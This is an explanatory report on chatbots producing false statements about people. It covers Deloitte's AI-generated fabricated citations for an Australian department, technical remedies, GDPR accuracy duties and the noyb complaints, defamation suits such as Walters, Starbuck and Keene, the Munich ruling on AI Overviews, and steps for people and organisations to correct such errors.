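| What the system does and how it works | Which model does it use, and will you tell us before you change it? |
| How it reaches its results | Can a user open the passage behind each statement? |
| Where the training data came from and whom it covers | How similar are those people to our applicants or patients? |
| How the supplier tested it, including unusual cases | How often did it confuse namesakes or invent an accusation, and who checked? |
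| How error rates differ between groups | How often does it wrongly flag people in each group? |
| How the supplier protects the model from tampering | Who can alter it, and how would we find out? |

The EDPS warns that many suppliers give vague or limited information. A buyer should be wary of a single figure such as "98% accurate". This figure describes the statistical accuracy of the whole system, while the accuracy principle in data protection law concerns whether each person's data are correct. The figure also depends on how strictly the supplier's reviewers judged errors, so the buyer should test the software on its own files before signing.

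The guidance lists human review as a way to double-check a model's predictions. Given the experiments, a buyer should ask any supplier that relies on human review how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

### How Deloitte's review failed

Deloitte had several of these safeguards when it reviewed the system behind Australia's welfare compliance rules. According to its letter of September 2, 2025, which the Australian Department of Finance released, the whole team had received training on the limits of generative AI and the importance of checking output against source materials. Staff also reviewed the output before using it and corrected some errors, but they missed others.

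The client, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had assessed and approved the use of ChatGPT-based tools to analyse computer code. The errors arose when Deloitte's staff, just before issuing the report, used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". A model asked to complete a citation may guess the missing details, though the task looks harmless. A full list of uses would have given the department a chance to object.

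The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations reviewed Deloitte's work, but nobody appears to have had the task of opening the sources. Three days before the delivery date, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, which the department later released. Nine concerned broken links and three page numbers. The timetable then gave Deloitte one day for corrections.

In August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors after hearing from a welfare academic. The list included two books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. The report cited one of them on five pages, but Crawford confirmed that neither existed. A second enquiry concerned a quotation from a judge, supposedly from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. A reviewer who opened the order would have found this in minutes. If the report had 150 references, checking them all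 at ten minutes each would have taken 25 hours.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client disputed this, saying Deloitte had apologised but never mentioned AI. The client also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use. It demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a partisan source, puts this at less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract.

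The clean-up was more thorough, but it also shows how hard manual checking is. The department checked the references one by one and marked each as accurate or in need of review. One reference gave the wrong number for an ombudsman's report. The department caught this twice, then marked the same reference as accurate a few lines later. Grouping identical references would have prevented that, and the department could have planted errors to estimate how often it marked incorrect references as accurate.

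A nonexistent article on choice and responsibility in social security was attributed to Carolyn Adams. The corresponding entry in a column headed "Deloitte reference" is a real article by Adams about the Australian Information Commissioner's office. If Deloitte meant this as a replacement, it matched the author's name better than the subject. Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw an independent review, and the firm delivered corrected versions on September 26. It maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

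Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must now declare any planned use of AI when they quote for government work, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026). The department was also changing its standard contracts to state that consultants remain fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI. Declaring AI use would have drawn attention to the citations, but neither the declaration nor the contract change requires anyone to open the sources.

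## Correction, complaints and liability after a false statement

Somebody who finds a false statement in a personnel file or a published report can open the document and correct it, as Deloitte eventually did. A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, rather than editable text, and an invented fact may not exist anywhere until a user asks for it. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, so its developer had no single wrong date to replace.

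### What a developer can change

A public figure found that ChatGPT repeatedly got his date of birth wrong, and asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but this would block everything else about him too. (noyb is a privacy campaign group based in Vienna.)

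Blocking a name works quickly, and Jonathan Turley believes OpenAI blocked his. But blocking also removes true information, affects everyone with the same name, and may fail if a user asks about "the mayor of" a town without naming the mayor.

A narrower remedy is an output filter, a second program that checks each answer and blocks any containing a particular claim, such as that a certain man has a criminal conviction. The developer has to keep a list of names and accusations, which is itself sensitive. A filter broad enough to catch rewordings may also block a true answer, such as one explaining that the accusation was false.

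Adding search to a language model helps only if accurate pages exist and the system picks the ones about the right person. Several of the lawsuits described below concern summaries that Google's AI generated from search results.

Model editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model, for example, names a different company when asked who employs Nora Whitlow. The change may not apply when the question is reworded, or to related facts such as the town she works in, and it can affect answers about other people. The developer also needs to know the correct fact, so the man whose birthday was misstated would have had to give OpenAI the correct date.

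Unlearning is further training that makes certain statements less likely. It makes most sense when the model learned a falsehood from its training text. If the model was guessing someone's birthday, suppressing one wrong date still leaves 363 other wrong dates. Training it not to answer questions about that person's birthday would suit the problem better.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
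|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | Nearly all answers that use the name | Indirect questions, and namesakes who lose their answers too |
| Output filter | Known accusations | New accusations and unexpected wordings |
| Search | Guesses about facts that have a reliable page | Wrong, old or misread pages, and the model's own tendency to guess |
| Editing | One association, such as a person's employer | Related facts and other wordings |
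| Unlearning | A falsehood learned from the training text | Fresh guesses, and sometimes traces of the old text |

A single clean answer doesn't prove that any of these has worked. Suppose the false statement used to appear in 5% of answers. Even if the developer changed nothing, the chance that 20 independent answers would all leave it out is

0.95^20 = 0.36

It takes 59 clean answers to bring that chance below 5%, and they should include different wordings.

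### The accuracy principle

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve.

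Other articles let the person concerned enforce this. Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data and any available information about its source. Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected, known as rectification, and Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain cases. An organisation normally has one month to respond. The UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

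noyb argues that these duties apply to chatbots as they do to any other product. One of its lawyers, Maartje de Graaf, says that a system that can't produce accurate and transparent results should not generate data about individuals. OpenAI's answer, as noyb quotes it, was that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research".

OpenAI can argue that "every reasonable step" includes only steps that already exist. But a model can already decline to answer, and declining questions about private people's birthdays would avoid the error without new research. The model would then give fewer useful answers, and it is debatable how many a company has to give up.

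In October 2026, Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* raised the prior question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Jansen's answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A comic story that a user requests about a real politician reads as fiction, whereas the answer to "Who is this man?" reads as fact.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

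Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT for information about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen has never faced such charges. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

The true details made the story worse, because they showed that it was about him and not a namesake. The 21-year prison sentence was also plausible, since that is the longest ordinary term in Norway. Holmen said he was most scared that somebody could read the answer and believe it, because some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

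noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. It also rejected OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Kleanthi Sardeli, another of its lawyers, said that adding a disclaimer "does not make the law go away".

By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and noyb accepts that the chatbot had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI told reporters that the complaint concerned an older version, which it had since improved with search. noyb replies that the system may still contain the false information, and that the GDPR covers data a company holds as well as data it shows to users. It argues that Holmen could be sure the story was gone only if OpenAI retrained the whole model.

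That last argument is weaker than it looks, because if the story came from a guess, the model may never have stored it, and a retrained model could produce another false story. Retraining would help more if the story had got into the training text. This is possible, since ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, according to noyb. Without a proper answer to an access request, Holmen cannot tell which of these happened.

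Neither complaint appears to have produced a published decision. Jansen reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles the Holmen complaint. OpenAI has its main European office in Dublin, so under the GDPR the Irish regulator leads on cross-border cases involving the company. noyb filed the birthday complaint in Austria in April 2024 and expected European regulators to cooperate on that case too.

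### What regulators have said

In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board's task force on ChatGPT took a view of disclaimers similar to noyb's. It accepted that a probabilistic system can produce made-up answers, but pointed out that users are likely to take the answers as factual, including those about people. The task force said that telling users about these limits is useful but doesn't satisfy the accuracy principle. Its report was preliminary and did not decide any complaint.

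The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives more weight to what a tool is used for. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, it said that a tool that helps game designers invent storylines doesn't need to produce accurate output, but one that summarises customers' complaints does. The EDPS's 2025 guidance for EU institutions also distinguishes this legal duty from statistical accuracy.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has since worked out the purpose test in more detail. Its *Accuracy, suitability and quality of data in processing personal data*, from July 2026, includes a table of workers with some salaries missing. One way to fill the gap for a worker in Valencia is to enter 22,250, the average of the two known salaries there. The figure is probably false for that worker, but the AEPD accepts that such data can be accurate enough for developing an AI system.

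The standard is higher when the output affects a particular person. It has to be true and current, and the person keeps the right to rectification whatever the purpose. For example, it would be wrong to refuse the Valencian worker a loan because of the invented salary. The AEPD also warns that a system's overall performance can hide errors about individuals, and calls for extra controls where those errors could harm people.

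A purpose test is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which writes both fiction and biographies. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, but that is less convincing now that ChatGPT looks people up on the web and cites its sources. CHIP Online's *ChatGPT için kritik karar* (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The classification makes it harder to treat factual questions as a side use, though it doesn't settle who is responsible for a false statement.

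### What a defamation claim has to prove

The GDPR can apply even if only Holmen saw the answer, but defamation law protects reputation, so the statement has to reach somebody else. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements of defamation under Delaware law: the statement is defamatory, reaches a third party (publication), refers to the plaintiff, is understood by the third party as defamatory, and causes injury.

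American plaintiffs also have to prove fault. Private individuals generally have to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Public figures have to show, with clear and convincing evidence, actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice doesn't require ill will.

Another American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that it does not shield a company from liability for what its own AI generates. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's claim.

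Most plaintiffs in the American lawsuits allege that the false statements were invented. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, described in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, a Utah man says that accusations of sex crimes appeared only in Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. *Battle v. Microsoft* is instead about the confusion of two people with similar names.

Sergii Grybniak's suits, which Volokh counts in Reason as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts, concern an inference presented as fact. Grok answered that both a regulator and a federal court had found securities fraud. The regulator had alleged fraud, but the court refused to decide the question without a trial, and Grybniak settled without admitting fraud. Newspapers often face similar claims over their summaries of documents, so courts have more precedent for these claims than for those about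 wholly invented statements.

### Why Walters lost

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the group and embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the case, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains. He sued OpenAI in Georgia.

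The judge refused to dismiss the claim at the start but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. The ruling depended partly on how a reader would understand the answer. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* says that the court considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, given "time for reflection". Riehl knew that ChatGPT could make things up. He testified that he did not believe the answer at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

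Walters also failed to prove fault. Haynes Boone reports that Walters offered no testimony, documents or expert evidence of negligence. The court treated him as a public figure on this subject and found no actual malice, because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce hallucinations and had warned users about them.

OpenAI's win is therefore narrow, as Quinn Emanuel also concludes. A recruiter, unlike Riehl, might believe the same answer about a job applicant and reject the applicant because of it.

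### Starbuck and Keene

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google about its chatbot long before he sued. In December 2023, he posted on X that Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. Google merged Bard into Gemini in early February 2024, and later that month the employee told him that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck says in his lawsuit that Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

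He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly produced after those letters, between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations of rape, abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and a shooting. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says the case is about Bard, but the statements date from after the merger.

Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google on July 24, 2026. Google had objected that he did not say who saw the statements. He named no one, but said that two people had approached him about such claims and that, according to output from Google's AI, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not reasonably accuse its AI of habitually making false statements and then rely on its output.

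Google is probably right about the evidence, since nothing in the ruling shows that the chatbot had access to usage records. But at this stage, a Delaware judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual claims if they are possible. Adams applied the same test to the AI's alleged admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. She called the theory sensational but allowed it to proceed. Calvert (2026) also uses the word "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

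The letters are better evidence of fault. In *Walters*, nobody had shown that OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he warned Google before the statements appeared, but he still has to show that the people responsible for the output knew. A company's legal department may have received a letter that its engineers never saw, and the court does not yet know what the letters said.

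The case can now move to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, but no court has ruled on whether Google defamed Starbuck. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two people who approached him could be a problem. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes that case as settled.

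James Keene's case concerns Google's AI Overviews, which allegedly stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene had gone to prison on a drug charge and then helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer there, a story that became the television series *Black Bird*. The Overviews appear to have conflated him with the man he informed on, much as Copilot attributed to a court reporter the crimes he had covered.

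Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a small site's report on the court file, says that Keene complained within days and that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and left open whether a disclaimer had appeared with the summaries.

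Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. In it, he alleges further false statements up to late September 2026, about sixteen months after the first, and lists people who saw the same or similar results. The list could spare him the difficulty Starbuck had with publication. Google had not answered the new complaint by mid-October.

### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction against Google over an AI Overview that linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court held Google directly liable. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the warning notice behind the summary concerned a different company.

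Google argued that it should have the protection search engines get when they list other people's pages. That protection lasts until somebody notifies them of an obvious violation and they fail to act. The court rejected this argument because the overview evaluates the results and summarises them in new words. The German broadcaster DW reports that the judges considered this an independent statement by Google.

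Although a search engine can't investigate every page it lists, the court also found that Google could have compared the overview with its own sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes how the publishers tried to make Google do so. Their lawyer sent a letter and an email on February 2, 2026. Google replied that it could not process the email, so they also used its online form, but the overview stayed up.

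Google also argued that users could open the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a misleading newspaper teaser, for which a publisher can be liable even if the full article is correct. The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* reports that only about 1% of users click on a source in an overview.

The decision is not final, and ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Google plans to appeal. German courts can grant an injunction without proof of fault, so the ruling does not show that the publishers could win damages. The Hamburg Regional Court had issued a similar order in September 2025, barring xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact.

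| Case | Warning before the disputed output | Disclaimer | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | None shown | Helped OpenAI, because the reader knew the risk | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Posts and two letters, allegedly | Not yet considered | Dismissal refused in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | Complaints from May 2025, before the later statements | Disputed | Amended complaint in October 2026 |
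| Munich publishers | Letter, email and online form, before Google left the summary up | Rejected as a defence | Injunction in May 2026, appeal planned |

### How much notice and disclaimers should count

In January 2026, Google told the judge in Keene's case that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts (summarised in Mealey's *Google*, 2026). A warning can matter, as Riehl's example shows, especially when the user is an expert with the original document at hand. But a warning on every answer does not show which ones are false, and Ding and colleagues' experiment showed that few users check the sources. Google's argument is also hard to reconcile with its presentation of the overviews as answers to factual questions.

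Notice seems a better basis for liability. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh argues that a company can be liable even under the actual malice standard if it learns that its software regularly produces a specific false statement and does not take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it. Under this approach, a company has to act only after it learns of a problem, and it can usually take the required steps, such as adding a filter.

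A complaint about one false statement may not prevent the next, because models do not always produce the same one. Four of the 22 statements about Starbuck say that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, so a letter about that claim would have given Google something specific to block. The shooting accusation appears only once, and Google could have prevented it only by blocking Starbuck's name or stopping its AI from making any accusation against him. A court will probably have to decide whether it is enough for liability that a company knows its model keeps producing false accusations of crimes against someone, or whether the company has to know about each accusation.

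Companies can reasonably reply that people will also send false notices. A politician could deny a real conviction, and a company that feared a lawsuit might block a true statement because it has little reason to defend one sentence in one answer. Requiring evidence from the complainant would reduce this risk, but it is difficult to prove that something never happened. As a workable compromise, the company could check whether its AI has a real source for the accusation and remove the accusation if it has none. The Munich court expected roughly this of Google.

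Private individuals have an easier standard to meet. Volokh thinks they could recover proven losses if a company designed its product negligently, for example by leaving out a reasonable check on invented quotations. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, a tort scholar, agrees that AI companies are much more exposed than traditional internet platforms, but finds the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim" than Volokh does. Ashley MacIsaac's suit over Google's summary may test another standard, because Canadian law doesn't require public figures to prove actual malice.

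### What a person can do

The cases suggest an order of work for somebody who discovers a false statement about themselves:

1. Save the exact question, the whole answer with its links, the date and the name of the product. Repeat the question in new conversations and record how often the statement appears.
2. Ask anyone else who saw it to save a copy. Keene's list of witnesses may turn out to be worth more than a chatbot's estimate of its own audience.
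3. Open the linked sources. If one of them is wrong, ask its publisher to correct it, because other AI tools may read the same page.
4. Write to the company through its official form and by letter. Quote the false sentence, attach evidence and keep the confirmation. "Your AI lies about me" gives the company much less to act on than the sentence itself.
5. In the EU or UK, cite the rights of access, rectification and erasure. If the company refuses or does not reply in time, complain to the national data protection authority.
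6. Test again after a few days, and then at intervals, with different wordings. Report any repetition, since it may show that the company knew and did nothing.
7. See a lawyer early if the statement is serious. The time limit for a defamation claim can be as short as one year, as it is in England.

It helps to say which remedy would be acceptable, since a private person may be glad to have their name blocked, while a consultant who depends on being found online may prefer a filter for one accusation. If the person goes public, news reports will repeat the accusation, and even a denial can be cited as support for it, as happened when Bing cited Turley's own denial as a source for the claim.

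A chatbot company's correction does not reach people who have already acted on the false statement. If an employer, clinic or government office used the statement, the person it describes should write to that organization separately, ask for the record behind its decision and request a new decision.

### What an organisation that repeated it should do

An organisation that passes on a false statement can be liable for it, even if another person or a language model wrote it first. In the Autofit case, the judge treated text from ChatGPT as the employer's own. English and American law often protect honest statements to people with a legitimate interest in them, such as a reference sent to a new employer. An organisation can lose that protection if it knows a statement is false, so it should act as soon as somebody disputes one.

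Suppose the charity's recruiter had sent three trustees the uncorrected profile of Nora Whitlow, which attributed her namesake's disciplinary fine to her. Whitlow hears of it and objects. The recruiter should first tell the trustees to stop using the profile, and pause the appointment if the trustees have not yet decided. The recruiter would then settle the matter by checking the fine against the panel's decision and Whitlow's membership number.

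Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data has to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Neither exception applies to notifying three trustees. The message should state plainly that the fine concerned somebody else, because a trustee who receives only a new version of the profile may remember the old one. If Whitlow asks who received the profile, the charity has to tell her.

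If the trustees had already rejected her, they should reconsider the decision, where possible with people who haven't seen the accusation. An apology alone would not give her a fair decision.

The charity should keep one copy of the original profile and the prompt, with restricted access, in case of a complaint or lawsuit. It should delete the other copies, including any in shared folders that its AI tools can search, or the fine could reappear in a later summary. It also makes sense to report the error to the chatbot's supplier and to check the same tool's profiles of other candidates.
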